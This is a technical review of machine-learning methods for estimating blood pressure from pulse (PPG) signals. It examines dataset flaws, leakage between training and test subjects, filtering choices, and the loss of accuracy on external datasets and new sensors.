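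| Database | People | Age (years) | Setting | Pulse sensor | Pressure reference | Systolic pressure (mmHg) | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, matched part | 10,282 | 61 ± 15 | Intensive care | Fingertip | Catheter in an artery | 123 ± 23 | Age, sex, medical records |
| UCI | 942, 4,254 or 12,000 | Unknown | Intensive care | Fingertip | Catheter in an artery | 132 ± 22 | None |
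| VitalDB | 6,090 | 59 ± 15 | Surgery | Fingertip | Catheter in an artery | 116 ± 19 | Age, sex, height, weight, medical records |
| PulseDB | 5,361 | 61 ± 16 | Intensive care and surgery | Fingertip | Catheter in an artery | 121 ± 22 | Age, sex; height and weight for VitalDB patients |
| PPG-BP | 219 | 57 ± 16 | Seated, after ten minutes' rest | Fingertip | Arm cuff, one reading | 128 ± 21 | Age, sex, diagnoses |
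| BCG | 40 | 34 ± 15 | Lying in bed | Clinical monitor | Continuous finger cuff | 121 ± 15 | At least age and sex |
| Aurora-BP | Over 1,000 | 21 to 85 | Laboratory and daily life | Wrist | Cuff | 75 to 220 (range) | At least age, height, weight |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations. The ages and pressures for MIMIC-III and VitalDB describe the 1,474 and 1,553 patients, respectively, whose data Moulaeifard and colleagues used. Individual studies of Aurora-BP have used only about 500 of its participants.

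A catheter gives the best reference blood pressure, but doctors place one only in people who are critically ill or having surgery, many of whom are sedated or have unstable circulation. Databases of healthier people have weaker references. In PPG-BP, for example, each person has one cuff reading and three 2.1-second recordings, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a model tracks changes in a person's blood pressure.

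Patients also contribute very unequal amounts of data. PulseDB averages 978 segments per person (about 2.7 hours), but in one of its subsets the number ranges from 1 to 14,833 (41 hours). Potail and colleagues point out that the longest recordings come mainly from intensive care. A network trained on every segment would learn mostly from the patients who stayed there longest. Wang and colleagues avoided this by taking 400 segments from each person for their standard training and test sets.

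### What a missing field hides

The UCI database does not identify patients, so researchers cannot ensure that no patient appears in both the training and test sets. Wang and colleagues found papers that put its number of patients at 942, 4,254 and 12,000, and could not verify any of these figures. *A benchmark for machine-learning based non-invasive blood pressure estimation using photoplethysmogram* (González, Hsieh and Chen, 2023) lists 10,793 recordings after cleaning and gives the number of patients as unknown. Moulaeifard and colleagues reused these data and listed 10,793 patients, apparently counting each recording as a different person.

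The published spread of systolic pressures in UCI is also doubtful. González and colleagues give a standard deviation of 11.16 mmHg, but when they guessed the same pressure for every UCI recording, the errors had a standard deviation of 21.86 mmHg. Errors from a constant guess have the same standard deviation as the pressures themselves, so the true figure must be close to 22 mmHg. Moulaeifard and colleagues repeat the 11.16 mmHg figure. Anyone who relied on it would expect a constant guess to be wrong by about 9 mmHg on average, but the actual average error is 17.6 mmHg.

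Drug records would let researchers measure a model's error in patients receiving, for example, phenylephrine. *Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring* lists electronic medical records among the contents of MIMIC and VitalDB, but the cleaned datasets leave them out. PulseDB includes patient identities, so a researcher could look up the drugs in the hospital records, which is impossible with UCI.

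A missing or unreliable clock can also leave signals out of step with each other. In the MIMIC-III recordings, the electrocardiogram, pulse and pressure signals can be misaligned by up to 500 milliseconds, and the amount varies. Timing models need an accuracy of a few milliseconds, so Wang and colleagues advise researchers to use only the VitalDB part of PulseDB for timing.

Wang, González, Potail and their colleagues do not mention skin tone or contact pressure in their descriptions of these databases. Without skin tone data, nobody can check whether quality filters reject more pulses from people with dark skin or whether errors are larger for them. Age or a tight clip can make a notch faint, and nobody can tell which one is responsible without knowing the contact pressure.

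### The same people in training and testing

Data leakage occurs when information from the test set reaches the model during training. Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, measured its effect on PPG2ABP, a neural network that estimates the arterial pressure wave from a pulse recording. The network's developers cut recordings of about six minutes into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by five seconds, then randomly assigned 80% of the windows to training and 20% to testing.

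Every test window except the first and last in a recording shares its first half with one neighbour and its second half with another. The chance that at least one of these neighbours is in the training set is $1 - 0.2^2$, or 96%. The chance that both are is $0.8^2$, or 64%, and in those cases the training set contains the entire test window along with the correct pressures.

Mehta and colleagues retrained the network with three ways of dividing the data:

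| Division of the data | Mean error (mmHg) | Standard deviation of error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients in training and testing | 1.11 | 23.1 |
| Different recordings, but some from the same patients | 5.12 | 16.2 |
| Overlapping windows from the same recordings | −1.19 | 8.01 |

The result in the last row almost meets the 8 mmHg limit in the standard for cuff devices. When the network was tested on patients it hadn't been trained on, its errors spread slightly more widely than those González and colleagues got by guessing the same value every time on their version of the same source (21.9 mmHg). If a few patients were still in both the training and test sets, which is hard to rule out with this source, the true gap between the first and last rows would be even larger.

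Having the same patients in the training and test sets inflates scores even when no windows overlap. People's average pressures differ more from one another than one person's pressure usually varies during a recording. In PulseDB, the patients' average systolic pressures have a standard deviation of 17.2 mmHg, while the typical standard deviation within one patient is 11.9 mmHg. A model that recognised every patient and always gave that person's average would have errors with a standard deviation of about 13 mmHg without detecting any change in pressure, compared with about 22 mmHg for a single guess for everyone.

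*Blood pressure estimation from photoplethysmography by considering intra- and inter-subject variabilities* describes a test that supports this explanation. The researchers gave a regression model no pulse wave, only each patient's age, sex, weight and index number. It did about as well as wave-based models whose training data included the test patients. An index number contains no physiological information, so it can help only by identifying the patient.

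Wang and colleagues saw the same effect during training. They trained a network on pulse and electrocardiogram signals from 2,506 people, and after each pass through the data they tested it on new segments from these people and on segments from 279 others. The two test groups had almost the same average pressure and spread. At first the network predicted roughly the average pressure for everyone. Its errors on the people it had trained on then fell throughout the 100 passes, but its errors on the new people began to rise within the first 20, so most of what it learned after that applied only to the people it had trained on.

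Dividing segments at random between training and test sets can make a poor model look excellent. One study in Wang and colleagues' review tested the same kind of network with both types of split. The correlation between estimated and actual systolic pressure was 0.22 when the training and test sets contained different people, and 0.97 when the researchers divided all the segments at random.

Potail and colleagues describe less visible routes for leakage. If researchers use the whole dataset to choose features, set quality thresholds or calculate averages for scaling the signal, the test data influence the model before training begins. Doing these steps on the training data alone prevents this. Testing on different people from those used in training is still only a minimum, because patients in one database share a hospital and a type of sensor, and external tests often give larger errors.

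### Dropping the extreme pressures

Researchers often remove very high and very low pressures as outliers or probable measurement errors. Mehta and colleagues found that one team had kept only systolic pressures from 75 to 165 mmHg, and two others had kept only those from 75 to 150. In Mehta and colleagues' own version of MIMIC, pressures ranged from 65 to 200.

They trained the same network, with separate patients, on all three ranges. The table compares the spread of its errors with a rough estimate of the spread from always guessing the same pressure. The estimate assumes that, before any values are removed, the pressures follow a bell curve with a mean of 132 mmHg and a standard deviation of 22 mmHg.

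| Systolic pressures kept (mmHg) | Network: SD of error (mmHg) | Constant guess: SD of error (mmHg, estimated) | Network as a share of guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–200 | 15.8 | 21.8 | 72% |
| 75–165 | 14.0 | 18.9 | 74% |
| 75–150 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 77% |

The network's error spread fell by 22% from the widest range to the narrowest because the test became easier. The error spread of a model that ignored the pulse and always made the same guess would also fall, and on these figures the network's advantage over that model shrank slightly.

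Under the same assumption, the narrowest range excludes about a fifth of the readings. It leaves out everyone with moderate or severe hypertension, which begins at 160 mmHg, and many people with mild hypertension. A network trained only on pressures up to 150 mmHg is unlikely to output a higher one, so a person with a systolic pressure of 185 mmHg would probably get a reading at least 35 mmHg too low. That person needs an accurate reading more than most, and accuracy at very low pressures matters too, because they can be a sign of shock.

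A database can include very low and very high blood pressure readings without taking in a lot of bad data. Wang and colleagues set aside a test set of 242 people in which 14.6% of systolic readings are at or below 100 mmHg and 15.5% are at or above 160 mmHg. Both shares are about three times the minimum in the standard for cuff devices.

### Keeping only clean signals

Hospital recordings contain gaps, noise and jumps when a patient moves or a sensor slips, so every team has to remove some segments. A common way to choose them is autocorrelation, which compares a signal with a copy of itself shifted in time. The score is high when each beat looks like the last, and the software discards segments that score below a threshold.

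Mehta and colleagues report that one team trained its network on less than 5% of the MIMIC data after cleaning, and two other teams used less than 10%. To test how such cleaning affects the score, Mehta's team raised the autocorrelation threshold for its own network from 0 to 0.8. The dataset shrank by 63%, and the standard deviation of the error fell by 29.7%.

An autocorrelation filter removes real irregularity along with noise, so it may discard a cleanly recorded signal because the patient has atrial fibrillation. Weak pulses from cold hands or a failing circulation are also more likely to fall below a quality threshold. A model's accuracy on the remaining segments therefore measures how well it works on people with regular, strong pulses who are keeping still.

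Wang and colleagues used a different filter for PulseDB. They aligned the pulse wave with the catheter's pressure wave and kept a segment only if the correlation between the two was at least 0.9. They did this because previous teams had screened out faulty catheter readings by rejecting diastolic pressures below 60 mmHg, which also removed genuine low pressures. Comparing the wave shapes avoids that cut-off.

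A watch could never apply PulseDB's filter, because it has no catheter signal to compare with the pulse wave. The filter also favours segments in which the pulse wave closely resembles the pressure wave. When small arteries tighten or sensors press too hard, the two waves can differ in shape even if both sensors work properly. PulseDB may therefore contain too few of the cases in which pressure is hardest to infer from the pulse, and a good score on it could overstate how well the same model would do on unfiltered signals.

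Heavy filtering is not always necessary. González and colleagues kept 79% of the segments from UCI and about 94–95% from three smaller sets. Their rules still excluded heart rates above 140 beats a minute and gaps of less than 10 mmHg between systolic and diastolic pressure, both of which can occur in shock.

### How models perform when people stay apart

González and colleagues designed their benchmark to remove most of these faults. They ran 11 models on four datasets with the same cleaning steps and no calibration. Five models used measured features of the pulse, three took the raw signal and output two pressures, and three reconstructed the whole pressure wave. For three of the datasets, they kept each person's data on one side of the split and balanced the pressures across the groups. For the fourth, UCI, they could not confirm that no patient appeared on both sides.

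They compared each model with a constant guess, the average pressure in the training data. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) is the ratio of the two average errors:

$$MASE = \frac{MAE_{\text{model}}}{MAE_{\text{constant guess}}} \times 100\%$$

The table shows results for systolic pressure. A MASE of 100% means the model did no better than the guess. The Sensors dataset contains 1,195 MIMIC-III patients. Three models could not run on PPG-BP because it has no continuous pressure wave.

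| Dataset | MAE of constant guess (mmHg) | MAE of best model (mmHg) | MASE of best model | Models no better than the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 17.61 | 15.60 | 89% | 2 of 11 |
| UCI | 17.62 | 16.59 | 94% | 2 of 11 |
| BCG | 12.30 | 11.42 | 93% | 4 of 11 |
| PPG-BP | 16.38 | 13.06 | 80% | 2 of 8 |

In 10 of the 41 tests, a trained model did no better than predicting the same pressure for everyone. The best models reduced the average error by only 6–11% on three of the datasets. For diastolic pressure, the best model on each dataset reduced it by 8–10%. The lowest standard deviation of systolic errors was 14.8 mmHg, far above the limit of 8 mmHg, and it came from BCG, which has a narrow range of pressures.

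The 20% gain on PPG-BP is the most encouraging result, but it might come from signs of ageing in the arteries rather than from blood pressure itself. The dataset covers ages 20 to 89 and includes people with hypertension and diabetes. In the invented example, a model that reads only age from the pulse had an average error 22% lower than a constant guess.

The team then repeated the experiment with a random split, which put the same people in both training and testing. The error (MASE) on UCI and BCG fell from between 92% and 98% to below 60% in some cases. It changed less on the other two sets, which have only about nine and three segments per person. UCI has about 38 consecutive segments per recording, and BCG has about 76 per person. Consecutive segments have nearly the same pressure, so a model that recognises the person can largely predict it.

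### How common these faults still are

Mehta and colleagues surveyed 22 earlier studies, finding overlap between training and test data in eight and unable to tell in six. The review by Cisnal and colleagues shows that the problem has continued. Of 73 studies that used a test set or cross-validation, 48 (66%) did not keep the people in the training and test data separate. Some of these models are calibrated to each user, so their developers may have deliberately used the same people in both. This is harder to justify for calibration-free models, which have to work on new people. The review's table includes 44 studies of calibration-free models and marks only seven as having tested on separate people.

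Cisnal and colleagues also rated each study's risk of bias. For the independence of testing, they rated 63% of studies as unclear, 37% as high risk and none as low risk. The review's combined estimate of bias in systolic pressure is only 1.12 mmHg, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because always guessing the average pressure would also give a bias close to zero.

Potail and colleagues compared six studies published between 2017 and 2026. The two earliest had average systolic errors of about 9 and 11 mmHg, and two from 2024 and 2025 had errors of about 2 mmHg. Neither of the low-error studies reports whether it used different people for training and testing. The only one of the six that clearly did so throughout its evaluation had an error of 9.43 mmHg. The apparent progress could therefore come largely from easier tests.

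Argüello-Prada and Castaño Mosquera (2025), in *Exploring supervised machine learning models to estimate blood pressure using non-fiducial features*, reported a mean absolute error of just 0.44 mmHg for systolic pressure with their best model. They recruited 56 people outside hospital, to limit the effects of illness and drugs, and recorded each person's finger pulse for two minutes after a cuff reading. They then cut the recordings into 30-second windows that overlapped by 25 seconds, which gave 1,120 windows, or 20 per person. Their data are public.

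The paper describes dividing the data into ten balanced groups, but does not mention keeping each person's windows in the same group. All 20 windows from one person carry the same cuff reading, so a model could get the reading right by recognising the person. The results for different kinds of model fit this explanation. Based on the paper's figures, a constant guess would have a root-mean-square error of about 14.7 mmHg. Simple linear models, which can hardly memorise 56 people, reduced it only to between 11.3 and 12.1 mmHg, while the most flexible models, which can, reduced it to 0.78 mmHg. These models' error would probably be far larger on people left out of training, and anyone could check this with the public data.

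## How much accuracy is lost on new patients and new equipment?

An external test runs a trained model on data from another source, so the people, the hospital and the sensor can all be new to it. This is closer to what happens when a developer trains a model on hospital recordings and then installs it in a watch.

### The same features, a different relation to pressure

Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023), in *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, compared the 12,000 intensive-care records of the UCI set with the 219 people of PPG-BP. They applied the same filter to both sets, converted them to 250 samples a second and measured 31 features of each pulse, leaving out raw pulse heights, which depend on the equipment. Their quality checks removed 55% of the intensive-care segments and 19% of the PPG-BP ones.

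Systolic pressures had a similar distribution in the two sets, so label shift cannot explain much of what follows. In intensive care, diastolic pressure was lower (64 mmHg against 72) and average heart rate was 6 beats a minute higher. A fast heartbeat shortens the whole pulse, so the team rescaled the time-dependent features. After this adjustment, 20 of the 31 features still had clearly different distributions according to the abstract, or 21 according to the results section. The intensive-care pulses tended to be narrower and more pointed, with a steeper fall after the peak and a lower second hump.

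If only the pulses differed, more varied training data might solve the problem. But their relation to pressure differed too, as the correlations with systolic pressure show:

| Feature of the pulse | PPG-BP | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the late part of the main peak relative to the early part | 0.50 | Below 0.10 |
| Slope from the main peak to the second peak | −0.48 | Below 0.10 in size |
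| Second-derivative ageing index | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Width near the top of the pulse | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Ratio $c/a$ from the second derivative | −0.28 | 0.24 |

Eight features had a correlation with blood pressure above 0.40 in PPG-BP, and all eight fell below 0.10 in intensive care. The correlation for $c/a$ changed sign, so a rise in the ratio goes with higher pressure in one set and lower pressure in the other. This is concept shift, and a model cannot fit both relations unless its input also contains something that distinguishes the two kinds of patient.

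Weber-Boisvert and colleagues suspect that intensive care contains clusters of patients who share a condition or treatment. In 35% of the intensive-care pulses, point $c$ lay below point $d$, compared with 5% in PPG-BP, and systolic pressure in those pulses was 10.7 mmHg lower on average. The ratios $d/a$ and $e/a$ were linked in PPG-BP but not in intensive care. Drugs that widen or narrow blood vessels can change these two ratios independently, so they could explain the difference, but the UCI set has no drug records to test this.

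The team then trained a support vector regression model, which fits a smooth curve to many features at once, on each set and tested it on both. They gave rare pressures extra weight, so their errors are not comparable with unweighted errors from other studies. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in pressure that a model explains. It is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and negative for one that does worse.

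| Trained on | Tested on | $R^2$ | Correlation | MAE (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPG-BP | PPG-BP, people left out | 0.63 | 0.63 | 13.96 |
| PPG-BP | Intensive care | −0.07 | 0.09 | 21.03 |
| Intensive care | Intensive care, records left out | 0.31 | 0.42 | 16.66 |
| Intensive care | PPG-BP | 0.12 | 0.45 | 16.68 |

Weber-Boisvert and colleagues call the loss of predictive power practically complete for all models. That is a fair description of the model trained on PPG-BP, whose outputs had almost no relation to pressure in intensive care. But the model trained on intensive care data kept some information about who had higher pressure. Its outputs on PPG-BP correlated with the true pressures at 0.45, slightly higher than on the intensive care data. They were still of little use as readings because their scale was wrong for the new people, and they stayed close to the average, with a standard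 deviation of under 6 mmHg.

This second model's mean absolute error rose only from 16.66 to 16.68 mmHg, but its $R^2$ fell by more than half, so comparing only the errors would miss the drop in performance. The starting score may also be too good, because one person can have several records in the UCI set.

### Deep networks on four outside datasets

A network that learns from the raw signal might find features that generalise better than these 31. Moulaeifard and colleagues tested this with their five networks, trained on up to 900,000 ten-second segments. On new people from PulseDB, the network they chose for external testing had an MAE of 13.9 mmHg for systolic and 8.5 mmHg for diastolic pressure. According to the abstract, its errors on four outside datasets were 10.0–18.6 mmHg for systolic and 5.9–10.3 mmHg for diastolic pressure, which suggests a modest loss of accuracy, or even a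 gain.

The team trained nine versions of the network, on surgical patients, intensive-care patients or both, with three ways of selecting the data. The range for outside data uses the best version for each dataset, but a developer could not identify that version without reference pressures from the new setting. The range also leaves out the UCI dataset, where the best systolic error was 19.7 mmHg.

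The table covers two of the versions, one trained on surgical patients and one on both groups. On new people from the same source as their training data, they had systolic errors of 12.70 and 13.97 mmHg, each about 15% lower than the error from always guessing the median pressure. The first column of errors comes from the benchmark by González and colleagues and shows the error from guessing each dataset's own average. The second column estimates the error of a model that ignores the pulse and gives everyone the surgical patients' average of 116 mmHg, assuming that pressures follow a bell curve.

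| Outside dataset | Guess: its own average | Guess: surgical average (estimated) | Network, surgical patients | Network, both groups | Best of nine versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors (intensive care) | 17.61 | 23 | 18.45 | 21.15 | 16.27 |
| UCI (intensive care) | 17.62 | 22 | 25.05 | 24.73 | 19.70 |
| PPG-BP (seated) | 16.38 | 19 | 18.69 | 25.03 | 18.69 |
| BCG (mostly healthy) | 12.30 | 13 | 10.05 | 14.99 | 10.05 |

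The network trained on both groups did worse than guessing each dataset's average on all four datasets, and the one trained on surgical patients did worse on three. This is a strict comparison, since a model used in a new setting would not have the local average. Compared with guessing the surgical patients' average, the surgical network's error was about 5 mmHg lower on Sensors and 3 lower on BCG, almost the same on PPG-BP, and 3 higher on UCI. So some of what it learned carried over to Sensors and BCG. For diastolic pressure, the two networks had errors of 6.9 to 10.8 mmHg, compared with roughly 7.4 to 8.9 for guessing each dataset's average.

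Adding intensive-care patients to the training set raised the systolic error on three of the four datasets and barely changed it on the fourth.

A network's error can be lower on an external dataset than on its own patients when blood pressure varies less there, as it does in BCG. The standard deviation of systolic pressure is 18.9 mmHg among the surgical patients and 15.3 mmHg in BCG. Always guessing the average gives an error of about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or about 15 mmHg for the surgical patients and 12 mmHg for BCG. The surgical network's error was 85% of this baseline on its own patients and 82% on BCG, so its skill was about the same on both.

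PulseDB also has a harder test set with many very high and very low blood pressures. On this set, the error of the network trained on both groups rose to 20.1 mmHg, but guessing gave an error of 25.5 mmHg. The network therefore beat guessing by 21%, a larger advantage than it had on ordinary patients.

### Between two hospitals, and within one

PulseDB allows a test with fewer differences between training and test data, because both its halves pair fingertip signals with catheter pressures. One half comes from intensive-care patients in Boston and the other from surgical patients in Seoul. A network trained on the Boston patients had a systolic error of 14.87 mmHg on the Seoul patients, against 14.88 for always guessing the Seoul median. A network trained in Seoul had an error of 20.29 mmHg in Boston, where guessing gave 17.69. Both networks lost their whole gain over guessing when tested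 on patients from the other hospital.

Networks trained on the MIMIC half had systolic errors of 33 to 41 mmHg on Sensors. Predicting the MIMIC training average for every Sensors patient would give an error of only about 20 mmHg. Moulaeifard and colleagues question MIMIC as the main source of training data because these networks transferred poorly. But Sensors also comes from MIMIC-III, and so from the same hospital, so a different population cannot be the main cause. Two different teams cut, filtered and cleaned the recordings, which may matter, although the surgical network had about half the error on the same Sensors files. A network can evidently become very sensitive to something in its training signals that is unrelated to the patient.

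The team also compared the surgical network's error on each dataset with the earth mover's distance between the training pressures and that dataset's pressures. This distance is the average amount the training pressures would have to shift to match the dataset's. The error rose with the distance, which the team reads as a sign that mismatched pressures are a dominant cause of the lost accuracy. The evidence is thin because it comes from only five datasets. A model that ignored the pulse and always predicted the surgical average would show the same pattern, as the estimated column in the table suggests, so the correlation does not show how the network's use of the pulse wave changes between datasets.

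Differences in blood pressure between the training patients and new patients matter partly because networks do worst at pressures that are rare in their training data. Schrumpf, Aust and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of deep learning based blood pressure prediction from PPG and rPPG signals*, grouped the errors of several networks into narrow pressure bands and found that errors grew as pressures became less common. A clinic with many hypertensive patients would therefore get larger errors than the training hospital, even if a given pulse waveform indicated the same blood pressure in both places.

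### Reweighting the training data

If the mismatch in pressures were the main problem, a simple remedy should work. Moulaeifard and colleagues divided the pressures into bins and gave each training segment in bin $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \max\left(1, \frac{h_{\text{test},i}}{h_{\text{train},i}}\right)$$

where $h_{\text{train},i}$ and $h_{\text{test},i}$ are the shares of the training and outside data in that bin. If 10% of the outside readings but only 4% of the training readings lie between 140 and 150 mmHg, each training segment in that range counts 2.5 times. Common training pressures that are rare outside keep a weight of 1.

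On the outside datasets, this improved 40 of 72 results, slightly more than half. The average gain was 2.66 mmHg for systolic and 0.86 mmHg for diastolic pressure. The systolic average conceals three very different outcomes:

| Training data | Average change in systolic error on the outside datasets |
|---|---|
| Intensive care | 10.3 mmHg lower |
| Surgery | 1.3 mmHg lower |
| Both | 3.7 mmHg higher |

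The large gain comes from the networks that had the worst errors to begin with, such as one whose error on UCI fell from 43.7 to 20.4 mmHg. Reweighting made the networks trained on both groups worse, in one case raising the error on UCI from 32.5 to 45.8 mmHg.

The best reweighted version, trained on surgical patients, had systolic errors of 17.0 mmHg on Sensors, 19.8 on UCI, 17.2 on PPG-BP and 10.0 on BCG. Reweighting requires knowing the distribution of pressures in the new setting, and always guessing the average of that distribution would be more accurate on UCI and PPG-BP and almost as accurate on Sensors. Reweighting can correct for label shift but not for concept shift, which Weber-Boisvert's correlations suggest is present.

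### A smaller loss between two sensors

In *Generalization Capability of a Neural Network for Blood Pressure Estimation from Photoplethysmography* (Aguet, Van Zaen and colleagues, 2022), a team in Switzerland found much better transfer. They trained a network on surgical patients from VitalDB, whose signals came from a finger clip, then tested it on 101 surgical patients in Lausanne, who placed a fingertip on the camera of a Samsung Galaxy S7 phone. The clip shines light through the finger, while the phone measures reflected light. Most of the VitalDB patients were Asian, and most of the Lausanne patients were white.

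| | Bias, systolic (mmHg) | SD of error, systolic (mmHg) | SD of error, diastolic (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New VitalDB patients, finger clip | −0.88 | 10.29 | 5.76 |
| Lausanne patients, phone camera | 1.13 | 12.86 | 6.99 |

The spread of systolic errors was 25% larger on the phone data, a much smaller loss of accuracy than in the other studies. Both spreads exceed the 8 mmHg limit for cuff devices.

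Unlike the others, the network received one earlier pulse from each patient, along with the catheter pressure at that moment, and estimated later pressures by comparison. This calibration removes most of the difference in average pressure between people and hospitals. On VitalDB, a rule that assumed no change after calibration had errors with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, and the network cut that spread by about half. Aguet and colleagues do not give the rule's result for the phone data. Pressure varied about as much within the Lausanne patients as within the Korean ones, so the rule's errors would probably have been similar, and the network would still have cut their spread by roughly a third.

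The two settings also had important similarities. Both groups were under general anaesthesia, with similar classes of drugs changing their blood pressure. In both, the team averaged each minute of signal into one clean pulse and discarded minutes in which the reference pressure varied by more than 10%, which removes some of the rapid changes that anaesthetists most want to catch. The result is good evidence that a calibrated model can still work after a change of fingertip sensor between operating theatres, but it provides little evidence about how the model would perform with a wrist sensor on someone who is walking.

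### Tests in intensive care

Heimark, Bøtker-Rasmussen and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit*, tested a model developed in the general population on critically ill patients. The model estimated blood pressure from pulse arrival time and heart rate, using a formula they had fitted to people tensing their muscles in an exercise test. In Oslo, 25 intensive-care patients wore a chest belt with an electrocardiogram and a PPG sensor while a catheter recorded their pressure. The team aligned the model with the first three minutes of catheter readings and used it to estimate pressure from then on.

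The systolic MAE was 7.6 mmHg, and the correlation between estimated and true pressure was 0.91 across all readings. Most of that correlation comes from the calibration, which identifies the patients with high or low pressure. Within each patient, the correlation was 0.23, so the model accounted for about 5% of the variation in that patient's pressure. A separate model for each patient, trained on the first half of that patient's recording, reached 0.39, or about 15%.

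The paper reports that both models meet the limits for cuff devices, with standard deviations of 7.2 and 6.7 mmHg. The first figure cannot be the standard deviation of the errors, because it is smaller than the MAE, which is impossible when the bias is near zero. The range the paper gives for about 95% of the errors implies standard deviations of about 10.9 and 9.0 mmHg, both above the limit of 8. The team recalibrated the model in more than half of the patients after nurses moved the reference equipment, which may have reduced the errors.

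The most worrying failures came when pressure fell and heart rate rose, a combination that can mark the start of shock. The general model missed the fall in all four such patients shown in the paper, and in three of them its estimate rose. A faster heart rate can shorten arrival time by itself, and the formula treats a shorter arrival time as higher pressure. On a ward, this error would hide the event that continuous monitoring is meant to detect.

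In *Blood Pressure Estimation for Hemodynamic Monitoring Using Reduced Photoplethysmography Features*, Lee, Sujanyal and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ten-minute finger-pulse recordings from 80 intensive care patients at the Mayo Clinic in Florida and tested it on 20 others. After calibration with the first catheter reading, the mean absolute error was 8.6 mmHg for systolic, 3.5 for mean and 2.6 for diastolic pressure. The standard deviation of the systolic errors was 11.1 mmHg, almost the same as in Oslo.

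The mean and diastolic figures look excellent, but pressure may change little in ten minutes, and the headline results do not compare the model with a rule that repeats the first reading. The model also detected all four episodes of low pressure in the test group, with one false alarm, but with so few episodes the true detection rate could be as low as 40%. All 100 patients came from one hospital and were measured with one sensor, so the study tests new patients but not new equipment.

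### From the clinic to daily life

None of the four outside datasets that Moulaeifard and colleagues used contains recordings from daily life, and later work such as *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests on the same four. The Aurora-BP dataset includes daily-life readings for some participants, along with laboratory measurements. Mieloszyk, Twede and colleagues, who describe the dataset in *A Comparison of Wearable Tonometry, Photoplethysmography, and Electrocardiography for Cuffless Measurement* (2022), recruited 1,125 people, almost half of them women and with several categories of hypertension.

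Potail and colleagues report that a test by Shen and colleagues on the daily-life part gave average absolute errors of about 14 mmHg for systolic and 10 mmHg for diastolic pressure. Always guessing the average would give the same errors in a group with standard deviations of 17.5 mmHg for systolic and 12.5 mmHg for diastolic pressure. Most datasets in this field have a narrower diastolic spread, so the diastolic estimates may be no better than guessing the average.

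Shen's errors were similar by day and by night. People move far less in their sleep, so if movement caused most of the error, it should have been clearly smaller at night. Posture, the strap, lower blood pressure during sleep and the model could all still cause errors at night.

*Context-Augmented, Session-Calibrated Blood Pressure Tracking from Photoplethysmography* (2026) reports smaller errors on Aurora-BP, under easier conditions. After calibration with one cuff reading, the model had an MAE of 8.3 mmHg for systolic and 6.3 mmHg for diastolic pressure. Participants returned 21 to 33 hours later, which tests whether a calibration lasts a day, but they followed the same supervised protocol. The model also received notes on that protocol, such as what the participant was doing, which a watch would not have. The paper warns that these notes may reveal how the data were collected.

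### Which change causes the loss?

Each of these tests changes several things at once:

| Move | Patients | Sensor | Reference pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI to PPG-BP, and back | Intensive care; seated and rested | Different fingertip sensors | Catheter; arm cuff | Most or all predictive power lost |
| Surgical to intensive-care half of PulseDB, and back | Seoul; Boston | Different hospital monitors | Catheter in both | No better than a guess |
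| Finger clip to phone camera | Under anaesthesia in both, in different countries | Clip; camera | Catheter in both | Errors spread 25% more widely |

The loss is smallest in the last test, where the least changes, but that is also the only one of the three tests with calibration. Such comparisons can't show how much of a loss comes from age, drugs or the sensor. Part of the apparent loss may also come from a mismatch between two ways of measuring the reference pressure, because the cuff reading in PPG-BP comes shortly before the pulse recording, while the catheter measures the same heartbeats as the sensor.

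Separating the causes of lost accuracy requires a different study design. Recording the same patients simultaneously with a clip and a phone would change only the sensor. Recording them with one sensor before and after a drug dose would change only the drug. The separate losses might not add up to the total, because the causes can interact. The effect of a tight strap, for example, depends on the wearer's blood pressure.

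Breaking errors down by type of patient would be an easier first step, but the main transfer studies do not do this. Moulaeifard and colleagues note that a substantial share of their estimates had small errors and another group had large ones, and that using clinical data to work out who falls into which group would be a major advance. Heimark and colleagues had two patients on drugs that raise blood pressure and four on drugs that lower it, too few to tell whether treatment affected accuracy. The main analysis in the context-augmented study included only 25 participants with the two darkest of the six standard skin types.

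*Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (Moulaeifard, Coquelin and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks 17 models. On new surgical patients, the best one had a systolic MAE of 12.3 mmHg, against 14.9 for guessing. Its estimates were within 5 mmHg of the true pressure 26% of the time and off by more than 7 mmHg 64% of the time, compared with 21% and 71% for guessing. The data come from VitalDB, which records each patient's age, sex and type of operation, so the team could check whether the accurate estimates come mostly from younger or healthier patients, a breakdown they call essential.

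### Heart rate and rhythm

Counting beats to measure heart rate does not depend on a learned relation, so the result does not drift towards a training average. The intensive-care patients in the UCI set had higher heart rates than the people in PPG-BP, and beat-counting software reports those higher rates.

A network can still help find the beats, and this benefit seems to transfer to new datasets. Pham and colleagues' network for repairing wrist signals, trained only on young volunteers, slightly improved resting heart-rate estimates on all three outside datasets that had a reference.

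Detecting atrial fibrillation lies between the two cases. The irregular timing carries over between sensors, but the software has to learn the boundary between fibrillation and other irregular rhythms. The 2026 benchmark also tested fibrillation detection, using 25-second recordings from a wrist device. The best networks had an area under the curve of 0.85, meaning that a randomly chosen segment with fibrillation would score higher than one without it 85% of the time. When the team set the threshold to catch at least 80% of the fibrillation segments, one of these networks correctly classified 75% of the segments without fibrillation.

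The people in the test set weren't in the training set, but the device was the same, so this is not evidence about other watches. Only five of the 24 people in the test set did not have fibrillation, so one person with frequent extra beats could change the second figure considerably. The team had also redivided the data, because the original division spread fibrillation unevenly between the training and test sets, which made the published scores too good.

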